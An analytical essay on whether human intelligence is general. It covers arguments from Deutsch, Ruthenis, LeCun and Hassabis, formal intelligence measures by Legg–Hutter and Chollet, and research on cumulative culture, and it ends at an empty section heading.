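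A universal mind could make discoveries by writing down every possible theory in order of length and testing each in turn, but there are far too many to test. Even with only 100 binary digits, about as much as a dozen letters of ordinary text, there are 2^100 possible theories, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

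Scientists begin with ideas they already have, as Maxwell did with fluids and gears, and reject most guesses without testing them. Deutsch gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. It would be easy to test, but nobody bothers because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Discovery therefore depends on making good guesses and recognising bad ones early, and a system can be Turing-complete but very bad at both.

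### Putting a new model to use

Ruthenis gave a more careful version of his position when the critic who had mentioned Rule 110 pressed him on it. He said that a universally capable system needs two things:

- a way to construct any mathematical object, so that it can describe any new environment
- an algorithm that can take any object so constructed and plan with it

He reserved the name "general intelligence" for the algorithm. Turing-completeness only lets a system construct the objects. A system with only that ability might build a perfect model of a new environment but be unable to use it, and would then have to learn by trial and error, as though it had no model.

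To illustrate the difference, Ruthenis imagines that you have forgotten everything about noughts and crosses. Someone tells you the rules and says that in an hour you will play against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily. You might play practice games in your head, but he thinks you would also notice useful things just by examining the rules, for example that the centre is a good square. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of an edge on two. By contrast, in his view, an animal has to taste a new fruit to learn whether it is good.

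The critic was not persuaded that people have a special algorithm for this. Computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and programmers have combined them with planning in many ways without a sudden leap in ability. A theoretical design called AIXI plans using every computable model of its surroundings, but the full version would need unlimited computing power, and the critic knew of no practical approximation that had improved results as much as other changes had. The critic thought the real gains come from accumulating good concepts and rules of thumb, which humans can do because they have language. The critic added that other animals also plan with abstractions. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is what produces such gains systematically, and that it becomes useful only in a mind that already has a rich model of the world.

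Ruthenis's distinction improves the argument because it identifies something that people have and a row of cells lacks. But noughts and crosses is weak evidence that the algorithm would work on every possible model, because anyone who learns the game already knows about lines, taking turns and opponents who want to win.

Science provides much better evidence, since engineers design lasers using quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in ordinary life. But it is not obvious what counts as being able to use a model. The critic pointed out that we say people understand 16-dimensional space, although they can't reliably manipulate 16-dimensional shapes in their heads and some computer programs can. People instead use algebra, treating a point as a list of 16 numbers and extending rules they learned in two or three dimensions. This works because someone found a way to connect the new space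 to a familiar one. To establish universality, Ruthenis would need to show that there is always such a connection and that people can always find it.

### Intelligence and speed

Ruthenis and Deutsch both treat speed as a mere quantity. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that we can separate speed from intelligence. He says it is natural to think that intelligence consists in producing behaviour that suits the circumstances, and behaviour that comes too late usually doesn't suit them. A universal machine can imitate any other machine but generally runs much more slowly, so it could be much less intelligent even though both eventually give the same answers. If its answers are clever, the intelligence may belong mainly to the program someone has loaded into it.

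The slowdown can be enormous. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, typically does about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or piece of a word. A person doing one operation per second without rest would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word of a reply. It would be odd to say that this person could converse as well as the model and lacked only speed.

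Easwaran also doubts that Turing would have moved from universal computation to universal intelligence. He considers a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter the best case that anyone has made for a universal kind of intelligence. They score a system by its performance in every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones:

score = sum over all environments of (performance × 2^−*K*)

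Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra binary digit halves the environment's weight. On this measure, universal intelligence comes in degrees, and a system can always improve by doing better in some environment. But the measure doesn't penalise a system for thinking slowly, so it doesn't capture Easwaran's point about speed.

### A reply for Deutsch and Ruthenis

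Deutsch and Ruthenis can answer many of these objections by denying that people understand the world by simulating it. Deutsch notes that many astronomers understand the motions of the planets as fully as anyone does, because one fairly simple theory covers all those motions. They don't have to memorise every recorded position. Ruthenis can make the same reply using his account of abstraction. With the right abstractions, a slow mind can understand a system that it could never simulate.

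On this reading, Turing's result has a smaller role. It suggests that we could represent any lawful process, at least on paper. Abstraction then has to make the representation small enough to understand. The 6,000-year calculation is irrelevant, because someone trying to understand a language model would look for the important patterns in what it does and ignore most of the arithmetic.

Some systems may have no such patterns. If the only way to know what a system will do is to run every step, no theory can provide a shortcut for us or for anyone cleverer. Deutsch replies that nobody can predict the numbers on a fair roulette wheel, but a person who knows how the wheel works can explain why prediction is impossible, and so understands the wheel as well as anyone could.

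This reply deals well with the two extremes. We can grasp short explanations, and when a system has no shortcut, there is little more to grasp. The cases in between are harder. An explanation might be far shorter than a full simulation and still have a million parts that make no sense separately. A human with a notebook could check each part and never see the point of the whole, while a larger mind could hold the parts together and see why they fit.

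Deutsch could say that this is only a shortage of memory, and that we could enlarge our brains. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepted that a slowly augmented version of themselves might come to understand anything, but doubted that it could explain what it had learned to the person they are now. The review on Fourmilab includes "intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that people might build. If we need such descendants, Rees was right about our present brains. Universality would then be a claim about what humans could become, and we would have to ask why a sufficiently augmented chimpanzee wouldn't qualify too. Ruthenis's answer is that the chimpanzee lacks the planning algorithm, which more memory would not supply.

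### Whether universality arrives all at once

Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is all or nothing because it inherits this feature from Turing-completeness. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't do everything a complete one can. Similarly, he expects an AI system's abilities to increase sharply once it acquires the general algorithm, though perhaps after a delay, since the algorithm might at first have few resources or little influence over the rest of the system.

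Ruthenis expects the jump because a universal system could keep inventing abstractions by itself, using each one to invent the next. A system that is not yet universal needs something outside it, such as experiments or a training signal, to correct its rules of thumb whenever it enters unfamiliar territory.

The commenter who had asked how Ruthenis knows that humans are generally intelligent agreed that universality is binary. But they expected the abilities behind it, such as the complexity and generality of what a system has learned, to grow fairly continuously. A system would become universal when those abilities passed some threshold, which need not cause any dramatic change. The commenter thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 had already passed it. They also granted that chains of abstractions could create a new feedback loop, but pointed out that AI research already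 has others, such as better AI helping researchers build better AI. They saw no reason to expect the new loop to be much more powerful.

Like Ruthenis, Deutsch expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful, and he thinks that imitating people better and better is not a path to it. He presents this partly as a guess. Consciousness, explanation and the rest seem to have arrived together in humans, and he knows of no plausible argument that they can come separately, though one species is a small sample. The critic with the low threshold disagrees with both, holding that ordinary computers passed the only sharp threshold long ago and that later progress has come from more memory and better algorithms.

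Another commenter suggested a mathematical analogy that helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose that each new idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. One original idea then produces this many altogether:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ... = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

| *r* | Total ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The commenter gave the series without saying what *r* stood for, but this interpretation fits Ruthenis's chains of abstractions. A mind will eventually run out of ideas unless *r* is at least 1. That threshold is sharp, but *r* can rise smoothly, and a mind just below the threshold already has many ideas before it runs out.

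The analogy also shows why a sharp threshold need not cause a sudden jump. In the first ten generations of ideas, a mind with an *r* of 0.99 has about 9.6 ideas, and one with an *r* of 1.01 has about 10.5. Only the first mind has a limit, but an observer could easily fail to tell them apart. A visible jump would require *r* to rise well above 1, or the generations to be very short.

Ruthenis expects the generations to be short for a machine, because it could follow chains of ideas much faster than people can run experiments. That speed would help only if existing data contain enough information for many new discoveries. He thinks they do, and cites AI programs that are better at working out how proteins fold than any method people had devised by hand. The data apparently contained the information needed for a better method, but people had missed it.

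## The case that human intelligence is specialised

Yann LeCun, the AI researcher Hassabis was answering, rejects the claim that human intelligence is general. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. On the podcast that started the exchange, he said it makes no sense to use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder quotes him as calling our apparent generality "simply an illusion".

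LeCun explained the illusion in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. We seem general to ourselves because we can cope with all the problems we can imagine, but we can't imagine the problems outside our comprehension. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of generality, but LeCun needs separate evidence that humans are specialised, since a mind with no limits would also cope with every problem it could imagine.

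### Chess and the people who invented it

LeCun's favourite example is chess, at which he says "we suck". A position often has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering roughly 30^4, or 810,000, sequences. Computers can search through huge numbers of these, but people don't have the memory to do so. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget would not be able to beat us at chess.

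In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) apply the point to Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. They also appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. In their view, the tasks we find easy are those our ancestors had to do to survive, and these are not necessarily simple.

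Hassabis replied that it was amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess and everything else "from science to 747s". This repeats the argument from transfer by shifting the question from how well people do one thing to how many different things they can do.

Hassabis has the stronger argument here. A person who loses to a chess computer can still have a far wider range of abilities than the computer, just as a decathlete who loses a race to a sprinter is still an all-round athlete. The $30 gadget also supports his side, because people worked out how to build it. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans can quickly learn many remarkable things, but say that we adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. That range does not include chess or calculus. Goldfeder and colleagues can answer that this is why we are bad at both,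 but a species that could learn only foraging tasks should not be able to do calculus at all.

### Scrambling the optic nerve

LeCun's other examples concern perception. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. The brain would still receive the same information. LeCun is certain the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the scene would now arrive far apart.

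Nobody has tested this prediction on a child, but it is plausible. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though not nearly as well as bats do. Human perception seems to rely on wiring suited to particular kinds of input.

Science doesn't have to rely on the same wiring. A scientist with a recording of the scrambled signals could look for fibres that tend to be active together, guess that they come from neighbouring points in the scene, and gradually reconstruct the picture. This would be slow and need a computer, and it would rely on the same fact that the visual cortex does, that neighbouring points tend to look alike. But it would recover a picture that perception could not. Our senses can therefore be specialised even if our ability to reason about their signals is much less so.

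### Counting the functions a brain could compute

LeCun also argues by counting. Take a system that receives three yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of input. A function assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. One of them answers yes whenever at least two of the inputs are yes. The number grows extremely fast:

| Inputs | Patterns | Functions |
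|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| *n* | 2^*n* | 2^(2^*n*) |

If each of the million fibres in the optic nerve is treated as a yes-or-no input, there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of patterns. The correct figure strengthens his argument.) A generous guess is that a brain can store 10^16 bits, which would give it at most 2^(10^16) possible states. If each state computes one function, the brain can compute at most 2^(10^16) functions. The exponent in that limit has 17 digits, while the exponent in the total number of functions has 301,030.

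Goldfeder and colleagues use this kind of reasoning against Hassabis's claim that brains are approximate Turing machines. They doubt the claim, but say that even if it is true, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is correct, but chimpanzees and all possible computers are also confined to slivers. Even if every atom in the observable universe stored one bit, the exponent would have only about 80 digits. The argument therefore can't show whether the human sliver is unusually wide.

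Almost all of the missing functions are also patternless. LeCun points out that, by any measure of complexity, nearly everything is random. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of 100 binary digits has a description shorter than 90 digits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. The only way to specify a typical function of a million inputs is to list all its answers, and the list would not fit in the universe. There is no theory of such a function to find, so a mind that can't learn it isn't missing one.

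LeCun's more interesting suggestion is that there could be strong structure in how gas molecules move that we are not wired to perceive. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, ignore the position and speed of each molecule, and call the missing information entropy. If such structure exists, our inability to perceive it would be a real limitation, close to what philosophers call cognitive closure, but LeCun offers this only as a possibility.

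### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's most general argument is that no learning system can be good at everything. He relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, of which David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997. For learning, the result is that no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, if we average over all possible problems and count each one equally.

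The system with three inputs shows why. Suppose two learners have seen the correct answers for six of the eight patterns, and each time the answer was the same as the first input. In the two remaining patterns, the first input is yes in one and no in the other. The first learner expects the rule to continue, so it guesses yes and then no. The second expects the rule to break, so it guesses no and then yes. Four of the 256 functions fit the six known answers, and they differ only in the last two:

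| True answers | First learner's score | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no | 2 | 0 |
| no, yes | 0 | 2 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The sensible learner and the perverse one do equally well, whatever the six answers were and however the learners choose their guesses.

The result depends on counting every function equally. In a world with regularities, some learners are much better than others. Suppose the world contains only eight of the functions: always yes, always no, and the six that either copy one of the inputs or reverse it. Then only "copy the first input" fits the six known answers, so the first learner gets both remaining cases right and the second gets both wrong.

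The theorem shows that a learner has to make assumptions. General intelligence is therefore impossible if it means doing best on every conceivable problem, as Hassabis accepts. But the theorem doesn't establish how narrow the assumptions must be. A preference for simple rules, or an expectation that nearby things affect each other more than distant ones, could help a learner study planets, genes and gases. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that a learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Those tasks may be few compared with 2^(2^1,000,000) and still include every science we have.

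Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a specialist should do better. This assumes that the system has to learn each task separately, but someone who learns to add can then do endlessly many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can do harm when they compete. We have to look at science to find out how much its tasks have in common, because the answer doesn't follow from the theorem.

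Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They conclude that the same AI should not also fold our laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't describe human intelligence well, because the people who built AlphaFold can presumably fold laundry too.

### Universal intelligence

The theorem loses its force if some problems count for more than others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter construct the measure that Easwaran discussed, which gives simple environments more weight. After looking at some 70 definitions of intelligence, they summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts. It sends actions to its environment, which sends back observations and rewards, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In full,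 their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with a fixed limit on the total reward each can give.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces μ.

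There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would make the total infinite. The weights have to shrink somehow, but shrinking them with complexity is a choice.

Legg and Hutter justify the choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 34. Although the formula fits the evidence, 34 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that the weights are meant to encourage agents to use Occam's razor. An agent that expects the simplest continuation will do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

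*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems reasonable, because the environments an agent will actually face may not be simple, and the length of the shortest program depends partly on the programming language. The measure is also impractical as a test, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

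Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments, but a scale doesn't require any system to reach the top. They also apply the no-free-lunch theorem to definitions that cover everything computable. This argument doesn't work against Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simpler environments more weight, so agents' scores differ. A chess computer scores close to zero because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one, while an agent that can find simple patterns anywhere scores highly.

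On this measure, science is good evidence of considerable generality in humans, though it can't establish that they would get the highest possible score. Much of science consists of finding short laws behind complicated observations, which is the ability the weights favour, and people have done it in many settings. But all of those settings belong to one universe, and the sum includes simulated worlds with entirely different laws. Our success with electrons and enzymes is only indirect evidence of how we would do in those worlds.

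### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter noticed that the time an agent has to learn matters. An adult can do more than a child, but the child may adapt faster, and an agent with enough time could solve many problems just by trying everything. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence solely as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

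*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) condenses the definition into a ratio. Slightly simplified, it is:

intelligence = speed of acquiring new skills / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge includes whatever is built in, such as the structure of a brain. Suppose two students reach the same standard in Russian after a year of lessons, but one grew up speaking Polish, a related language. The other started with less relevant knowledge, so on this measure she is the better learner. Chollet's full definition also accounts for the range of tasks and how different they are from anything the system has met before.

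The ratio explains why chess skill impresses us in a person and not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a broader ability to learn it. But Chollet says that programmers can give a machine as much skill as they like, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

Carlsen also looks much better on this measure, since he can't have played more than a small fraction of the millions of games that some programs played against themselves while learning. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their proposal for AI is closest to Chollet's, but they measure the speed of learning. A program can play its millions of games within hours, so on their measure it beats Carlsen at learning chess as well as at playing it.

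Chollet describes two old views of the mind, one as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms and the other as a blank slate that can learn anything, and says that both are probably wrong. He calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a contradiction in terms, but "general" can mean broad without meaning unlimited, as it does in "general store".

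The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of it. That is enough for the argument from science, which doesn't need a complete definition of intelligence.

On Chollet's measure, how much scientific ability shows about a mind's intelligence depends on what the mind started with. Recognising faces takes great skill, but evolution supplied much of it, so it is weak evidence of intelligence. Skill in organic chemistry is much stronger evidence. Science in general would be slightly weaker evidence if Liebenberg is right about tracking. Maxwell's discovery of the electromagnetic field is stronger evidence than a student's mastery of Maxwell's equations, because the student gets the concept from a teacher.

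### What LeCun and Hassabis really disagree about

Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is about what "general" means. Hassabis calls a system general if it could learn anything computable with unlimited resources. LeCun wants to reserve the word for a system that could solve every problem, and says there can never be one. Each could accept most of what the other says about chess, brains and finite memory and still keep his own definition. They could use Legg and Hutter's scale or Chollet's to say how general humans are without settling whether that is enough to call them general.

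Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling. They reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general will aim too low and build imitations of people. This could be true, but it is a reason to choose a different goal for AI and has no bearing on what humans can learn.

Even if everyone stopped using the word "general", there would still be a factual question about how far human learning reaches beyond what evolution built in. If LeCun is right, people should do worse as a subject gets further from the objects, places and animals that our ancestors dealt with, and should eventually fail. Quantum mechanics is a hard case for him. On the usual account, an electron has no definite position until someone measures it, quite unlike the objects that infants keep track of. Physicists find this almost impossible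 to picture, as he would expect, but they still make very accurate predictions by using mathematics instead.

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that scientists succeed by inventing abstractions that leave out the details they can't predict. For example, the planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which was very hard to describe by rules until astronomers pictured the Earth as another planet going round the Sun. Then it was obvious that the Earth would sometimes overtake the others. LeCun considers this search for the right representation the root of science and perhaps of intelligence. Ruthenis could agree with nearly all of this, and his case that human intelligence is general rests on the same ability to find abstractions.

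They disagree about whether people can always find the representation they need. LeCun thinks they may not be able to for cells and their chemical pathways, which he describes as too complex for a single human to understand. He hopes that AI models will predict how these behave. He also mentions materials whose properties no small set of equations seems to capture, such as two sheets of carbon that conduct electricity without resistance when one is rotated 1.1 degrees relative to the other. His view will look weaker if biologists and physicists find theories of these systems that a person can grasp, and stronger if machines go on predicting them accurately for decades and nobody can explain why the predictions work.

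## The case that science belongs to cultures, not to single minds

LeCun thinks cells may be too complex for a single human to understand. Many humans together might still understand them, and scientists rarely work alone. Maxwell got the idea of lines of force from Faraday and learned his mathematics from teachers, who had learned it from earlier mathematicians. Some anthropologists and psychologists conclude that science is evidence of what cultures can do, and only weak evidence about the individual minds in them.

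The long delay before science began is a good reason to take seriously the view that science belongs to cultures. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and those people had brains about as large as ours. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) found that the brain's shape kept changing and reached its present form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even if the latest date is right, people with modern brains lived for nearly 1,400 generations before Galileo began his experiments some 400 years ago. Natural selection had no time to adapt people to physics, so what changed was mostly what they could learn from one another.

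Researchers call this process cumulative culture. Knowledge and technique build up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

### Henrich's collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells stories about explorers who ran out of food, such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made bread from a fern called nardoo. The explorers also ate nardoo, but they probably did not know how to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they died. Another member of their party survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that had taken generations to develop.

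In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that new ideas also come from the group. In their account, innovation comes mainly from lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements, which all become more common when people are well connected and copy one another accurately. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* goes further and claims that an innovation doesn't require a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't require a specific neuron.

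In 2004 Henrich published a simple model of how the size of a group could matter. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and occasionally a learner does better than the model. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. If α is seven times β, skill improves in a group of more than about 616 people and declines in a smaller one. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the threshold is about 1,670 people. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) dispute that population size explains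 such changes in the archaeological record.

The model shows how identical brains could produce very different technology. But brains still matter, because they help to determine α and β. A group of animals that copied badly and never improved on what they saw would lose its skills at almost any size.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, used a computer game in which people made virtual artefacts to test how individual reasoning and learning from others affect innovation. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected. The players' own reasoning also contributed a good deal to the innovations.

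### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

Henrich argues that culture supplies much of what people think about. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that it also supplies some of the mechanisms they think with, which she calls cognitive gadgets. Reading is the easiest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so nobody has an instinct for reading, yet a practised reader can hardly look at a word without reading it. Heyes's *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* extends the idea to imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people think and want). Her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) adds causal understanding to the list.

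A study of deaf adults in Nicaragua gives the idea some support. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) compared the first people to use a new sign language, which had few signs for mental states, with younger people who had learned a richer version. The older signers were worse at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. They improved over the next two years, as they learned more signs for mental states.

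If causal understanding is also a gadget, Liebenberg is probably wrong to suggest that the form of scientific reasoning is innate, and science depends even more on culture. But causal understanding is the most doubtful item on Heyes's list. Critics also object that she separates genetic from cultural inheritance too sharply, and they interpret the evidence from twins differently.

In Heyes's view, though, general mechanisms in each child's brain build the specialised gadgets, using information from other people. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes a "genetic starter kit" that includes greater social tolerance and attention to others, along with expanded powers of association and self-control. None of these is specific to any one subject. Heyes therefore still credits the individual with something quite like general intelligence, although a modest sort that would achieve little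 alone.

### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, wanted to know how humans differ from other apes before school has much influence on them. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and six concerned other individuals. These were some of the success rates:

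| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later let them learn everything else. They took the results as evidence against general intelligence, by which they meant an equal improvement in all kinds of thinking. The experiment doesn't rule out general intelligence in the broader sense, since a child who can learn whatever other people know from them has that kind of intelligence.

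The chimpanzees were also much older, at ten years on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The children's similar performance on physical tasks therefore doesn't show that humans are no better than chimpanzees at them.

Herrmann and colleagues also mention the possibility that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, since the children were better at three of the four causal tasks. That ability would be very useful in physics.

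Dean, Kendal and colleagues later tested for cumulative culture directly. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, they gave children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three stages, each harder than the last. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were stickers for the children and carrot, apple and grapes for the chimpanzees and monkeys.

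Fifteen of the 35 children reached the third stage, but only one of the 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins did. Letting other chimpanzees watch a trained demonstrator hardly helped. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away 215 stickers, and every child who reached the third stage had received at least one of these kinds of help. Dean and colleagues concluded that this combination of teaching, copying and sharing made the children's success possible.

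They had not tested children alone, however. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, did so with the same box:

| | Time with the box | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in groups | 2.5 hours | 15 of 35 |
| Children alone | up to 20 minutes | 9 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees in groups | 30 hours | 1 of 33 |

The help was useful but not necessary. Children in groups did better overall, mainly because more of them got started, but the difference at the third stage was small enough to be due to chance.

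Reindl and colleagues point out that researchers define "cumulative culture" in two ways. Some require only that a technique improve as it passes between individuals. Others also require a result that no individual could reach alone, and solving the box isn't such a result. The box experiments therefore can't show that groups of children achieve more than single minds can, but they do show that a lone four-year-old has a better chance of solving the box than a chimpanzee with companions and far more time. The children had probably come across buttons and dials before, but the difference between individual children and chimpanzees still looks considerable.

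### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) gave adults in Lille a mechanics problem. Participants could make a four-spoked wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each spoke. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on where its centre of mass was at the start.

Participants worked in 14 chains of five. Each saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds, then had five attempts. To test their understanding, they then predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. Average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. Scores on the test of understanding stayed at about 4.5 out of 10.

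In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory for their successors. Their wheels were no faster than those in the chains without written theories. People who inherited a theory about the distance of the weights from the hub learned more about distance but less about the centre of mass, and vice versa. Inheriting a partly correct theory kept people from trying wheels that would have shown them the other factor.

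The participants did have some understanding of the wheel, though. The psychologist Olivier Morin said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect causal understanding is still understanding, and that the students avoided changes that would obviously have slowed the wheel. The study also didn't include a comparison with one person who had all 25 attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

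Teams in Lyon and Gothenburg repeated the experiment, and the Lyon team thought individual technical reasoning was important after all. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested 90 people in Gothenburg and found much the same trend in speed. They argue that social learning and causal reasoning are inseparable here, and that the experiment records what people do without revealing how they think.

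If the original interpretation is right, it explains well how people came to make excellent bows without a theory of elasticity. It explains physics poorly, because a physicist is supposed to know why the wheel speeds up. The chains produced something like craft, but their theories did not improve enough to become science. Participants could not question the people whose theories they inherited or argue with rivals. Scientists do both constantly, so the chains may have lacked a particular kind of culture. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) says that scientific institutions can make a crowd wiser by encouraging some ways of thinking and suppressing others.

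### Luria and the white bears

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria visited remote parts of Central Asia, where the government was opening schools and collectivising farms. This let him compare people who had never been to school with neighbours who had recently received a little education.

Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many of the villagers without schooling would not say. One replied that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that every place had its own animals. People with a year or two of schooling usually had no trouble. Luria concluded that reasoning from purely verbal premises depends on a person's education and way of life. If so, theoretical science relies on a mental skill that most humans in history never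 acquired.

Later psychologists read the interviews differently. Sylvia Scribner, who did similar research in Liberia in the 1970s, noticed that people who rejected a puzzle often reasoned perfectly well from premises of their own. Luria's villager seems to have argued along these lines:

1. I can speak only about what I have seen.
2. I have not seen the bears of Novaya Zemlya.
3. So I cannot tell you their colour.

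This argument is valid. He declined to set aside everything else he knew and accept a stranger's word. Scribner found that when people accepted the premises, they generally reached the right conclusion.

Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) found that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned more accurately from unfamiliar premises when the problem was set on a distant planet. A few words of introduction can't have given them the ability to reason logically, so they probably already had it and needed to know that this was a situation for using it. !Nam!kabe Molote's inferences about the wildebeest suggest the same, since he had no schooling in logic and still drew conclusions about an animal he couldn't see.

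Schooling still affects how people reason. Scribner and Cole (1981) studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn their own script outside school. Formal schooling improved their performance on syllogisms, but literacy in that script made little difference. School accustoms people to taking odd premises seriously, and scientists need that habit. Einstein, for example, had to ask what would follow if the speed of light were the same for everyone, whether or not this seemed sensible.

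### Discoveries made more than once

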